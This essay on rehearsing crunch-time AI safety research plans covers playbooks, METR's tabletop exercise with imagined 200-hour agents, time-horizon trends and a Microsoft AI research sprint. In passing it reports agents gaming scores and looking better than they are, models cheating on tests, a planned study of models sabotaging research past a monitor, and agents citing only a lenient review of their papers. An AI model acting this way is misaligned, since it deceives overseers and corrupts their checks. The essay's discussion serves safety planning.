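# Rehearsing crunch-time AI safety research plans with today's AI agents

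## Crunch time, playbooks and the reasons to rehearse

Crunch time is a short period in which AI can do much of the research on AI safety and the main safety decisions must be made. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Alignment, a large technical branch of it, is the effort to make such systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Many people in the field expect research agents (AI systems that plan and run research steps on their own, using code, data and other tools) to take over a large share of this work at about the time when the systems under study become hard to control. If they are right, a team will have perhaps a few months to use these agents well, and little chance to learn how during that time. Some teams have therefore started to rehearse by acting out the period in tabletop exercises, giving real problems to the agents they already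 have, or timing their work to see how much those agents help.

The phrase "crunch time" goes back to 2021, when Eli Tyre asked other alignment researchers what people should do in the meantime if most alignment research will happen in the last few years before very powerful AI arrives. Tyre called the whole century "crunch time" and the last few months to few years before such AI "final crunch time", but people have since dropped the "final". Tyre mostly suggested ways for individuals to prepare, such as learning the fields they will need, finding out how much rest gives the most output, practising picking up new tools, and spending a week or a month each year working without regard to cost. One respondent proposed fire drills, in which a team would spend a day or a week pretending that a leading lab had just announced a decisive system. The respondent had discussed the idea with colleagues,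 but they had never got around to holding a drill. Another respondent asked who would declare crunch time and worried that arguing over this could use up much of the time available.

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, stated the idea more precisely in an October 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Cotra pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely on AI to help make later AI safe. Anthropic researchers, for instance, have written about the systems that will take on "the first load-bearing autonomous alignment projects". Such a plan requires a window in which AIs are good enough to change safety research but still weak enough to control. People have to see the window coming, and it has to stay open for at least six months or a year without any drastic slowdown. If AI went from useful to vastly superhuman within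 days, there would be no time to carry out any plan. The window would also be of little use if the AIs were superb at improving AI but poor at everything else. Cotra thought the default might be about 12 months from the start of crunch time to systems that nobody could control, and would much prefer the world to take ten years or more.

Cotra guessed that the most likely failure would be companies keeping most of their AI labour on building better AI, rather than a technical problem. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, noted that no company had committed to redirecting a specific share of that labour. A rehearsal cannot settle what a company will do under competitive pressure, but it can show a team how it would use the labour if it became available.

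### What a playbook contains and what it assumes

A playbook is a team's written plan for crunch time. Its usual entries are these:

- the projects to hand to agents, and in what order
- the metrics that will count as progress
- the roles people will hold once agents do the hands-on work
- the compute, meaning time on AI chips, that each project may use
- the review rules a result must pass before anyone relies on it
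- the events that trigger each step, such as a new model reaching a stated score

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has published a rough example plan for an imaginary AI developer, Magma. Magma's planners think that vastly superhuman AI could follow within a year of automated software research. They plan only until one of three things happens: human researchers become obsolete, a long coordinated pause begins, or the company destroys itself. They stop there because Magma's staff might have much less influence afterward.

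The compute entry is difficult for a team outside the big companies. Cotra warned that a leading developer might keep its best model to itself or charge more than most outsiders could pay, because it could use the same chips to train its next model. She suggested that a funder could hedge by owning chips or holding shares that rise with the price of computing.

These entries depend on five assumptions, which a team may never have written down but must make to set a deadline or assign a reviewer.

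1. How much faster the work will go. A playbook that allows three months for a project that used to take a year assumes a factor of four.
2. Which step will then be slowest. Agents do not help equally with every step. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on the company's own research, puts the success rate of agents working alone at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. A team that guesses the slow step wrongly will have people waiting in one place and a queue in another.
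3. Whether people can check the output. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, treat it as an open question whether human oversight of AI research can keep pace as that research accelerates.
4. Whether results on small problems carry over to real ones. Agents mostly prove themselves on small models and on tidy tasks with a score attached. The systems that matter at crunch time will be larger, and much of the work on them will have no score.
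5. How long adoption takes. A capable agent is of no use to a team that has not yet given it access to the code, written down what it needs to know, or agreed on who may act on its results.

Assumptions about checking results, and about whether those results carry over, most need an early test. If they are wrong, nobody may ever notice, because a flawed result that gets past its reviewers looks the same as progress. They are also harder to test than assumptions about speed or adoption, where a wrong guess affects the schedule within weeks.

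### Tabletop exercises, pilots and measured studies

A tabletop exercise is a structured role-play in which people act out decisions in an imagined situation. It takes little time and few people. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran one in two hours with three of its researchers, giving the players imaginary agents far more capable than those of the day. METR ran the exercise because a team needs to work out its habits with AI before it depends on them. Role-play is well suited to exploring which step will be slowest and how long adoption will take, since players soon notice what they are waiting for and what their organisation would have to change. It also produces an estimate of speed, but this is only the players' guess. It is little help with questions about checking the agents' work, because there is no output to check.

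In a pilot, a team gives today's agents a real research problem and studies the output. Anthropic has done this with a single well-scored problem and with a set of ten alignment failures. Because a pilot produces real output, reviewers can look for errors in it and try the agent's method on data or tasks that the agent never saw. This makes pilots the main way to test whether people can check the work and whether results carry over. Pilots are a weaker test of how much agents speed up research, because usually nobody does the same project without AI for comparison, and the team has picked a problem that it expects agents to manage.

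A measured study times the same kind of work with and without AI. The strongest form is the randomized trial, in which researchers randomly choose who gets the AI or which tasks allow it, so they can attribute a difference in outcome to the AI. This is the best test of speed, and the records often show where the time went. But a trial needs many tasks short enough to compare, and the projects in a playbook are few and long. Trials also suffer from selection effects, which distort the results when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out.

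### The case for starting now

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation group Apollo Research, argued in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* that it was already time to start. He distinguished pipeline automation from research automation. In pipeline automation, people design the process and AI runs it. For example, researchers were using language models as early as 2022 to write test questions that probe a model for bad tendencies. In research automation, AI takes over the process itself, including the choice of what to try. Hobbhahn thought many safety pipelines could be automated immediately. He doubted that the models of the time could do research automation, but thought teams should prepare for models that could. Anthropic's later pilots, in which agents both propose and run experiments, have made some of that doubt outdated.

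Hobbhahn argues for moving quickly because different kinds of safety work become automatable at different times and some things take a while to build. He expected agents to help with evaluations and monitoring well before they could help with predicting how AI might cause harm. A team that misses the earliest useful model loses the progress it could have made, and it enters the next round with a less safe system because the developer built that system without the method the team could have found. His ideal is a pipeline that lets a team plug in each new model on the day of its release and get better safety work that same day. He also asks the field which safety method anyone could count on to yield a predictable gain from a billion dollars of compute.

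For the period when agents can run whole projects, he recommends two things that belong in any playbook. Researchers should write well-scoped proposals in advance, since ideas become the limiting factor once projects take little effort to run. They should also build metrics that can withstand score gaming, or raising a score without achieving what it is meant to measure. Agents may produce thousands of proposals, people will have little time to read them, and some of the agents may be trying to look better than they are.

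Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has roughly estimated how much AI labour safety research could lose to delays and other obstacles. Greenblatt imagines, "quite optimistically", one year with "3x" AIs and one year with "10x" AIs. The scale comes from *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, where a 3x AI is as useful to an AI company, for making more powerful AIs, as having its employees run three times faster. The two years together would supply about 13 years' worth of labour. Greenblatt then supposes that integration delays, the overhead of working safely and the difficulty of speeding up safety work in particular halve the benefit, leaving six additional effective years of work.

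Greenblatt's estimate is an informed guess that combines three losses. Rehearsal can help most with integration delay, but nobody has estimated how much of the missing half that delay accounts for. Still, if better preparation recovered a quarter of what Greenblatt expects to lose, it would gain more than a year and a half of research at today's pace.

There is some reason to think that integration is slow. *Building AI Research Fleets* describes an "institutional overhang", in which AI improves faster than organisations learn to arrange their work around its weaknesses. It compares this to factories, which needed new management and quality control before they benefited from assembly lines. The essay advises teams to keep documentation complete and current, so that agents have the context they need, and to make one person responsible for automation. It also advises them to start from the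 way they work now, because imagining the ideal automated lab invites too much theorizing. Cotra described similar slowness at Open Philanthropy, where a grant typically began with a junior member of staff and went through two to four layers of approval. Nobody would want a billion-dollar decision about AI labour to start that way, and Cotra did not know what process should replace it.

### Two objections

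Critics of early preparation often point out that better models will make it obsolete. For example, a team might spend three months building tools to get around an agent's poor memory, only for the next model to have a good one. Hobbhahn expects AI systems as capable as top human researchers to supersede almost all of the preparatory work, but he still wants it done for the head start of a few months or years, so that each system can help make its successor safer. Some work is better postponed. If a coding-heavy project would take people most of a year now, but agents may soon do it in two months from a detailed plan, a team is better off writing the plan and working on something else.

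The strength of the objection depends on what human effort contributes later. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) offers two deliberately crude models. In the additive model, human and AI output sum, so once the AI's share is huge, whatever people did beforehand hardly matters. In the multiplicative model, AI multiplies the expertise that people bring, so each unit of research experience gained today counts tenfold at crunch time. This model fits if the bottleneck will be people's ability to direct agents and judge their results, much as a supervisor judges a graduate student. Rehearsals look worthwhile only under the multiplicative model. Much of what they produce, though, is knowledge of how reviewers get fooled and where projects stall, which should stay useful longer than any particular tool.

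The other, more serious objection is that parts of alignment are closer to philosophy or pure theory than to engineering. No experiment can settle whether a definition of a safe goal is right, and an agent that writes persuasively about it may mislead the people who have to judge. Some theorists conclude that this work cannot be handed over to AI agents at all. They add that automating only the experimental work could make matters worse by speeding up progress towards self-improving AI without a theory that would still hold for a far more capable system.

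One reply is to give agents only work that people can check. Even in theoretical research this covers a fair amount, such as proving a stated theorem. Cotra adds that much safety research looks very similar to ordinary machine-learning research, where feedback is quick, though she expects AI to lag in fields such as moral philosophy and policy design. A more ambitious reply is to automate the experimental research first, then use its results to make agents trustworthy enough for conceptual research. The difficulty remains, because trust earned on tasks with checkable answers would have to carry over to tasks without them, which is the fourth assumption in its hardest form. The objection therefore limits what a playbook can safely assign to agents. It is not a reason to skip rehearsing, since a team needs to learn which work it cannot check before anything depends on that work. How well a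 trial with weaker agents can identify that limit for stronger ones is a separate question.

### Time horizon

Playbooks need a measure of an agent's capability. The usual one is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A METR team that included Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced it. They timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, most of them in software, ran AI models on the same tasks, and calculated the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. The time horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019 and was around 50 minutes in March 2025.

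Time horizons have since grown much faster. On 20 November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that they were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

At the 27-hour horizon the agent fails half the time, and some work, especially where errors are serious and hard to spot, is worth automating only when the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Being shorter than 27 hours is therefore not enough reason to hand a job over. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimates also have wide error ranges and cover only well-defined tasks. Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real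 research. He points out that tasks a machine can grade are tidier than most work.

OpenAI's figures support his view of the current level. In October 2026 its agents succeeded alone on an estimated 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore a few hours, several times shorter than METR's 27. The trend offers less support for a sceptic, since the two rates were 23% and 13% in March. If a team's playbook triggers a step when the published horizon reaches some number of hours, the team may start that step well before agents can do tasks of that length in its own, messier work.

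### Speedup and Amdahl's law

Speedup is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A speedup of 2 means the task takes half the time, and a value below 1 means AI slowed the work. Published results often give the percentage change in time instead, which is easy to misread. In METR's 2025 trial with software developers, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, so a 100-minute job took 119 minutes, a speedup of 100/119, or 0.84. In February, METR (2026) published a later estimate that tasks took 18% less time with AI, which shortens a 100-minute job to 82 minutes, a speedup of 1.22. An 18% reduction in time therefore makes work 22% faster, and the gap between the two percentages widens as the reduction grows.

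A speedup on one step says little about a whole project. The link between them is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s for machines that run parts of a program in parallel. Let p be the share of the original working time that AI can speed up, and s the factor by which it does so. If the whole job took one unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − p, and the rest shrinks to p/s. The overall speedup S is the old time divided by the new:

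S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents make 80% of a project 10 times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its original time, which is about 3.6 times faster overall. Most of that time goes to the 20% that agents didn't speed up. Even infinitely fast agents would make the whole project only 5 times faster.

The formula assumes a fixed mix of work, but real teams can change theirs. If two lines of research are about equally promising and agents speed up only one, researchers can drop the other and make more progress than the formula predicts. Agents also create new work, mainly the need to check their output. If checking takes a tenth of the project's original time, the speedup in the example falls from 3.6 to 2.6.

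## METR's tabletop exercise with imagined 200-hour agents

METR mainly tests AI models. Early in 2026, its staff thought that by late 2027 new models might arrive so fast, and need so many new tests, that they could not keep up without effective help from AI. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, designed a game to explore that prospect. In March 2026, three colleagues spent two hours pretending they already had agents with a time horizon of about 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time human work. Kwa wanted to see how people would work with such agents, what would slow the work down and how much faster it would go overall.

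### The rules

In the exercise, only METR had the advanced agents, while everyone else had the AI tools of February 2026, when the best models had a horizon of about 12 hours. The players therefore still had to test that month's models with that month's testing software, and to email people whose tools had not improved. The players had versions of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, that suited the stronger models, and basic routines for managing projects. The agents ran twice as fast as the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time, and METR could afford to run them at that speed.

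Kwa gave the imagined agents the same uneven abilities as early-2026 models, but scaled up. The main rule was that an agent succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person 200 hours, and 80% of the time on 40-hour tasks. This rule applied to tasks with a checkable result that were about as messy as the average task in HCAST, one of METR's standard task collections. Kwa, as gamemaster, decided how well agents did on less checkable work. Agents could write as well as an entry-level METR employee, but only if they had the relevant context.

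Even on checkable tasks, these success rates leave room for a lot of failure. METR usually fits a logistic curve to such results, in which the odds of success shrink by the same factor each time the task length grows by the same multiple. In the game the odds are 4 to 1 at 40 hours and even at 200, so a task five times as long has a quarter of the odds. For a task of t hours:

odds of success = (200/t)^0.86

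Kwa's rules specify only two points on the curve relating task length to success rate. If the same curve holds for shorter tasks, the agents succeed on 94% of eight-hour tasks and reach 98% only on tasks of about two hours. A team that wanted 98% reliability before it stopped checking the agents' work would have to check almost everything except small tasks.

### Two days of work in forty minutes

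One manager and two researchers played themselves, with the priorities they had at the time. They spent the first 15 minutes choosing goals. Each turn covered half a working day and took 15 minutes, with five for a standup (a short team meeting) and ten for the work. The afternoon turn also covered whatever the agents did overnight. The players completed four turns, so the simulated work took 40 minutes in total. They spent five minutes on observations after each simulated day and finished with a 35-minute debrief.

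For every simulated hour, the players worked in parallel to enter what they and their agents were doing into a shared spreadsheet, and they consulted Kwa when they needed a ruling. On the first day, Nate Rush, one of the players, prompted an imaginary future Claude to improve METR's infrastructure for collecting data from people. On the second day, Rush was fully occupied with understanding what two colleagues' agents had built.

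Kwa had tried the game twice before with a single player, and some patterns appeared in all three sessions. Players stopped working out their ideas in detail before trying them. An agent could start on an idea immediately, so it made more sense to get a rough version within a couple of hours and revise it. Players spent their time understanding the results when a task was easy for the agents, and checking the work when it was near the limit of what the agents could do.

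The imagined agents could do perhaps 200 human hours of work overnight, but only on tasks that suited them, such as improving a well-defined metric. Researchers therefore had to plan their projects so that a long task of this kind was ready by evening. A playbook could call for a standing queue of such tasks, each with its metric already written and tested.

Choosing between ideas changed too. If agents can carry out ideas nearly as fast as a person can type them, a researcher might as well build the top three at once instead of only the best one. But this makes the project harder to follow, and Kwa expects that to remain a problem even when agents write dashboards to help people keep track.

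Kwa therefore predicts that researchers will do more of their work by writing design documents for agents to implement. Kwa also expects them to start long experiments before they know whether the project needs them, because waiting to find out would be worse than running an unneeded experiment. They will ask agents for evidence that the code matches the design document, such as tests, notes on where the agent implemented each line of the design, and in extreme cases a formal proof.

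### Predicting the reviewer

Tom Cunningham, another player, wrote a separate account. He imagined writing down his goals, having an agent draft an output, commenting on the draft and sending the agent back with updated goals. He might ask present agents for a clickable graph, but he expected to be able to ask the imagined ones for a report that was "readable, comprehensive, quantitative, verifiable". One of his sample requests was a table of benchmarks in which a second agent had audited every claim and marked it with a tick or a cross.

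Cunningham soon found that the agents could not speed up starting new experimental runs or getting comments from other people. He proposed having agents predict the results and comments. Each draft report would include the agent's best guesses at what particular senior colleagues would say, what any survey or benchmark still to be run would show, and how people on Twitter would react. The author could click on a guess to see the reasons for it, revise the draft in light of the guesses, and send it out only when real comments would teach him the most.

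This could save a round of review for every objection the agent foresees. But reviewers are most useful for raising objections that nobody foresaw, and those will still arrive late. An agent that revises a draft until no predicted objection remains may also have gamed the score, by finding wording that satisfies a particular colleague without fixing the error. METR could test the idea with its current agents by asking them to predict the comments on old drafts and counting how many of the serious objections they get. Nobody did this in the game, where both the reports and the predictions were imagined.

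Cunningham compared his role to that of a principal investigator, the senior scientist who runs a university lab, or a partner at a consulting firm. Both spend their time reviewing other people's work, giving advice and waiting for the next round. He thought this arrangement was efficient but risky. Many lab heads have no time to follow a detailed statistical argument, so their students have little reason to check one, and the lab may publish superficial papers. He worried less about this with agents because having them check work takes little effort. But this helps only if the checking agent is reliable where the first agent was not, and Kwa's players still expected to spend all their time checking when a task was hard.

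He also expected junior staff, who know the field less well, to struggle to contribute. He could not work out how agents should store reviewers' feedback. An agent has to decide whether a comment applies to one graph or to every future report, and what to do if the comment rests on a misunderstanding. It also has to keep arbitrary choices, such as fonts and software libraries, consistent across a project. A team could start settling these details now, with weaker agents.

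### The estimate of 3 to 5 times

Most participants guessed that they had done one to two weeks of work in the two simulated days. Kwa describes this as a speedup of around 3 to 5 times, though doing one five-day week of work in two days is a speedup of 2.5 times. The baseline is how METR worked in February 2026, when its staff already used agents, so the figure is not a speedup over working without AI. Kwa warns that optimism may have inflated the figure and that it would vary a good deal between teams.

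Kwa nevertheless uses the lower figure to relate speed to time horizon. If the gain grows as a power of the horizon, the exponent is the logarithm of the gain divided by the logarithm of the increase in horizon. Going from 12 hours to 200 is an increase of about 17 times, so a gain of 3 gives an exponent of ln 3 / ln 17, or 0.39, and a gain of 5 gives 0.57. Each doubling of the horizon then makes the team 31% faster with the first exponent and 48% faster with the second. After another 17-fold increase, the team would be 9 times faster than in February 2026 on the lower guess and 25 times faster on the higher.

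The starting point of 12 hours is also uncertain. It is METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and Lee gives its error range as 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had also just corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The same guesses by the same players lead to very different exponents across that range:

| Horizon in February 2026 | Increase needed to reach 200 hours | Exponent for a 3x gain | Exponent for a 5x gain |
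|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 40 times | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 12 hours | 17 times | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| 66 hours | 3 times | 0.99 | 1.45 |

A single exponent may be the wrong form. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The relation looks steadier above 30 minutes, which gives some support for using a single exponent over the game's range of 12 to 200 hours. But most of that range lies above 16 hours, where METR regarded measurements as unreliable on the task set it was then using. The exponent is best read as a summary of a few people's guesses from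 one afternoon.

### Six weeks with eight hours of agent work

After the game, Kwa sketched how a future METR project might run with such agents. The project would test how well AI models can sabotage research by passing notes through a shared scratchpad while a monitor watches them. Some of the models would first be fine-tuned, or given extra training for a narrow purpose.

| Step | Who does it | Time |
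|---|---|---|
| Think of the test and write a design document | Researcher | 2 days |
| Write the tasks, the test code and the fine-tuning experiment | Agent | 3 hours |
| Give provisional approval | METR leadership | 2 days |
| In parallel: run the test on public models (5 days), repair broken tasks (3), have contractors validate a sample (6), wait for access to an unreleased model (10), fine-tune public models (10) | Agent, researcher, contractors, AI company | 10 days |
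| Analyse the results and draft the write-up | Agent | 1 hour |
| Test the unreleased and the fine-tuned models | Agent | 2 days |
| Read through what those models did | Researcher | 2 days |
| Revise the analysis | Agent | 1 hour |
| Prepare a version for release | Researcher and agent | 2 days |
| Review the draft internally | METR leadership | 5 days |
| Review the findings before publication | AI company | 14 days |
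| Work in the comments | Agent | 2 hours |
| Review it internally again | METR leadership | 3 days |

The steps measured in days add up to 42 days, or about 1,000 hours including nights and weekends. The agent's separate steps add up to seven hours, and Kwa estimates its work at about eight, not counting the time the tests take to run. If the agent did those eight hours of work instantly, the project would finish less than 1% sooner. This is an example of Amdahl's law, since agents cannot speed up the steps that take almost all of the time.

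Approval and review take 24 of the 42 days, and the AI company's review alone takes 14. Cutting that review to four days would save 240 hours, thirty times as much as making the agent infinitely fast. Instant access to the unreleased model would save no time, because fine-tuning runs in parallel and also takes ten days. If both were instant, the project would be only four days shorter, because the contractors working at the same time would still need six days.

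METR's current practice suggests that Kwa has picked the right kind of obstacle. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one model involves about 1,000 runs, which in theory take about a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair and several people have to check the runs in which a model may have cheated. Kwa's schedule allows five days for 10,000 runs, and it already assumes that the agents keep the infrastructure working, which better agents might well do.

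The estimated gain of 3 to 5 times and this schedule measure different things. The players estimated how much work they got through, and a researcher can get through more by running several projects at once, as Kwa expects people to do. The schedule shows how long one project takes from idea to publication. Agents save a lot of labour on the three-hour coding step, which would have taken more than two weeks in 2024. But for the whole project to take a third of the time, it would have to have taken 126 days with the agents of February 2026, and nothing in the list suggests that. Both measures matter at crunch time, although a team that needs one particular result before a decision is due gains little from running four other projects.

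The length of the game probably contributed to the gap. It simulated only two days, which was too short for an outside company to return a two-week review or for a ten-day training run to finish. Players could see that they would soon be waiting, as Cunningham did, but they estimated their output before most of the waiting had begun.

Kwa thinks that organisations under competitive pressure will streamline their reviews. A safety team has reason to be careful about which reviews it streamlines, because someone finds a mistake during some of the 24 days. On other days a draft just sits in a queue, and the team can remove those delays with a playbook that includes access and review dates agreed with the company in advance. The schedule does not separate the two kinds of time, but a team could do so from the records of its own past projects, without any advanced agents.

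### When 200-hour agents might arrive

Kwa's group expected such agents in 12 to 18 months, between March and September 2027. Going from 12 hours to 200 takes about four doublings, so they were assuming one every three to four and a half months. That was close to the recent pace, which *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put at about 3.5 months, though it predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. At the seven-month pace that METR (2026) had measured since 2019, four doublings would take more than two years.

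The slowdown has not shown up so far. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give a doubling time of 3.6 months in METR's November update. At that rate, going from the 27 hours of the best public models to 200 hours would take 2.9 doublings, or a little over ten months. Counting from the update, models would reach 200 hours around the start of October 2027, just after the expected window ends. But the best public models came out somewhat before METR reported on them, so the trend may point to a date inside the window.

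However, the 12-hour horizon from February and the 27-hour horizon from November come from different sets of tasks. Comparing them directly would suggest that horizons took almost eight months to double, which contradicts the trend METR found. The newer set has much longer tasks, and Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that its human completion times are mostly estimates. Nobody can say exactly what an agent with a 200-hour horizon on the scale Kwa used would score on the new one.

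The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever assumptions the analysis used. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's task times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. If the 27-hour horizon were off by that much, the projected date for 200 hours would fall anywhere from late May 2027 to February 2028. This is a reason for a playbook to tie steps to what agents can do in the team's own work and to use the calendar date as a rough guide.

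The "200 human hours" of work that an agent with a 200-hour horizon does overnight might also replace far fewer hours of an experienced METR researcher's time. METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to the task, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the project would need less time.

Figures from inside AI companies give a rough idea of how much shorter agents' horizons are on real work. OpenAI's agents had a horizon of about three hours on real research tasks, a ninth of METR's figure of 27 hours. If that ratio held, the agents in the game would succeed half the time on ordinary research tasks of about 22 hours. The gap is wider at 80% success. Naam compares horizons that others extrapolated from METR's measurements with the companies' own data and finds them 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Applied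 to the game, that would cut Kwa's 40-hour tasks to about one hour. Naam also finds that the gap has been growing, so the ratios could be quite different by the time 200-hour agents exist. Still, they suggest that the game depended heavily on Kwa's rulings about messy work.

### How much a tabletop exercise can establish

Kwa devised the game, refereed it and wrote up the results. When a task had no clear check, the agents performed as well as Kwa thought they would. His rules called them "decent at messy tasks", and three players then reported how useful such agents felt. Their estimate of the gain therefore depends on Kwa's assumption about the agents and isn't evidence for it. Because nothing was built, the game also can't show how many errors the players would have missed.

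According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR has since asked models to design new evaluations, one of the messy tasks closest to its own work, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result supports Kwa's choice to have a researcher still think up the test in his schedule. The second raises a concern about Cunningham's plan, which needs agents that can anticipate an expert's judgement. But Faisal reports that METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR has few tasks of this kind, so a gamemaster has little evidence for deciding what a much stronger agent could do.

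Freezing the rest of the world at February 2026 made the game easier to run, but it distorts the result in two directions. By the time METR has 200-hour agents, the AI companies and contractors it waits for will probably have them too, which may shorten some of the waits. METR will also have more models to test, and they will be harder to test, which was its reason for holding the exercise, but the players faced only the present workload. They also had only basic routines for using the agents, and Kwa suggests running another version with the infrastructure to take full advantage of them. That version might well produce a higher estimate.

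Larger games give a better sense of what the format is good for. In the tabletop exercise *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and technology companies racing to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, nearly 200 hours in all. An independent specialist conducted structured interviews with the three lead facilitators about what they had seen. Theft of AI models or secret methods was among the most common events in every game, and companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally.

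Forty-three games can show that a pattern holds across different groups of players, but not that it will hold in the real world, because every group played by rules that set up a race. The effect on the people involved was clearer. The facilitators became much more worried about military conflict over AI and convinced that policies must cope with many possible futures. This testimony comes from people who ran the game, and one of the game's stated purposes was to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. It is good evidence that repeated play can change what people take seriously, but weak evidence that their new view is more accurate.

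The facilitators also noticed that even American players could not easily switch between playing presidents of different parties. METR avoided this by having people play themselves. Its players knew their own priorities, their colleagues and the usual delays, so their account of where they would get stuck deserves more trust than a stranger's, though they had no comparable knowledge of the agents.

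RAND, an American policy research institute, ran one of its exercises four times. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council, advising the president after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. They therefore asked for a way to identify an attacker quickly, along with sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan made before any crisis.

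This finding is useful because it identifies the fact that the rest of the decision depends on, but it does not show whether investigators could find the attacker in time. Many participants also thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but that was partly because the attack had already spread so far in the scenario RAND gave them. Smith and colleagues therefore present the report as "an initial view" of issues and options that policymakers might face.

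METR's most useful findings are that the players would be waiting for reviewers, that long overnight tasks need preparation, and that one person's agents can produce more than a colleague can follow. Each of these follows from how METR works and from agents being fast, so they would hold even if the exercise were fairly wrong about how capable the agents are, but the estimate of 3 to 5 times would not. Repeating the exercise with the same players and a second gamemaster who ruled more harshly on messy tasks would show how much the estimate depended on the gamemaster.

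Kwa hopes to repeat the game about once a month with different METR teams, and has proposed a version with 50-hour agents to help plan the following quarter. On the November trend, public models would reach 50 hours around the end of February 2027. Players could write down which steps they expect to be slowest and how much they expect to finish, then compare these predictions with their actual work a few months later. Predictions from a 200-hour game take much longer to check, and by then the team, its tools and its workload will have changed.

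## A 100-minute research sprint with AI tools at Microsoft

METR's players had imaginary agents, so they could only guess how much of the agents' work they would manage to check. *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes a session at Microsoft with real agents, in which three teams had 100 minutes to produce a research paper, using AI as they liked. The topic was not AI safety, but the teams had to decide what to rely on before they could read everything their tools had written, which is a problem that a playbook must plan for.

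### The session

Twelve applied AI researchers who already knew the tools volunteered from one internal group and formed three teams of four. A silent observer, also an AI researcher, sat with each team. With an orchestrator and a critic, seventeen people took part. Each team had to write an empirical paper on how to capture the evolution of a research idea, and find the gaps in it, when people and agents work together. The teams went through ideation, design, execution, analysis and writing, with a hard cutoff for each stage.

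The teams could freely use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. They picked from four styles of prompt (direct, collaborative, role-play and adversarial), and nobody told them how to word their prompts or divide the work. The observers logged each use of AI and whether the team accepted, modified or rejected the output or left the matter unresolved. Participants filled in short surveys between stages and faced critical questions in a final debrief.

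Once the teams had fixed their problem statements, Sankaran and Banerjee gave the same problem to an autonomous pipeline, in which AI does every step without human intervention. It produced a complete draft in the time remaining. Nobody scored that draft or the teams' papers, so the result shows only that a pipeline can finish a draft in that time. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents finished their papers, but most of the AI reviewing tools gave them harsh reviews. One lenient tool recommended acceptance, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports.

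### More output than the teams could evaluate

All three teams had trouble keeping up with their tools. One said its moment of greatest friction was "content consumption and assimilation". Another wrote, halfway through, that it had no time to take in the AI's results and make informed decisions about them. Two teams said they had kept going even though quality suffered. Copying text between Claude Code and the organisers' shared tool took some of the time they could have spent reading.

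Sankaran and Banerjee call this a consumption bottleneck, the gap between how fast AI produces output and how fast the team can evaluate it. They use "evaluate" to mean reading closely enough to catch a claim that is wrong in substance.

Suppose the tools produce g outputs an hour and the team evaluates e of them. After t hours, the backlog is (g − e)t, and the team has evaluated a share e/g of the outputs, regardless of t. For example, a team that receives 12 outputs an hour and evaluates 4 will have evaluated a third of them whether it works for one hour or ten, but its backlog will grow from 8 to 80 over that time. A later deadline helps only if people spend the extra time evaluating outputs and request fewer new ones.

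Outputs also differ in how long they take to check. As *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out, a brief answer can rest on an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. A playbook that allots reviewers' hours by page count will misallocate many of them.

The observers logged 33 interactions with AI. They recorded that the teams accepted one output, modified five and rejected none. They recorded no decision for the other 27 (82%).

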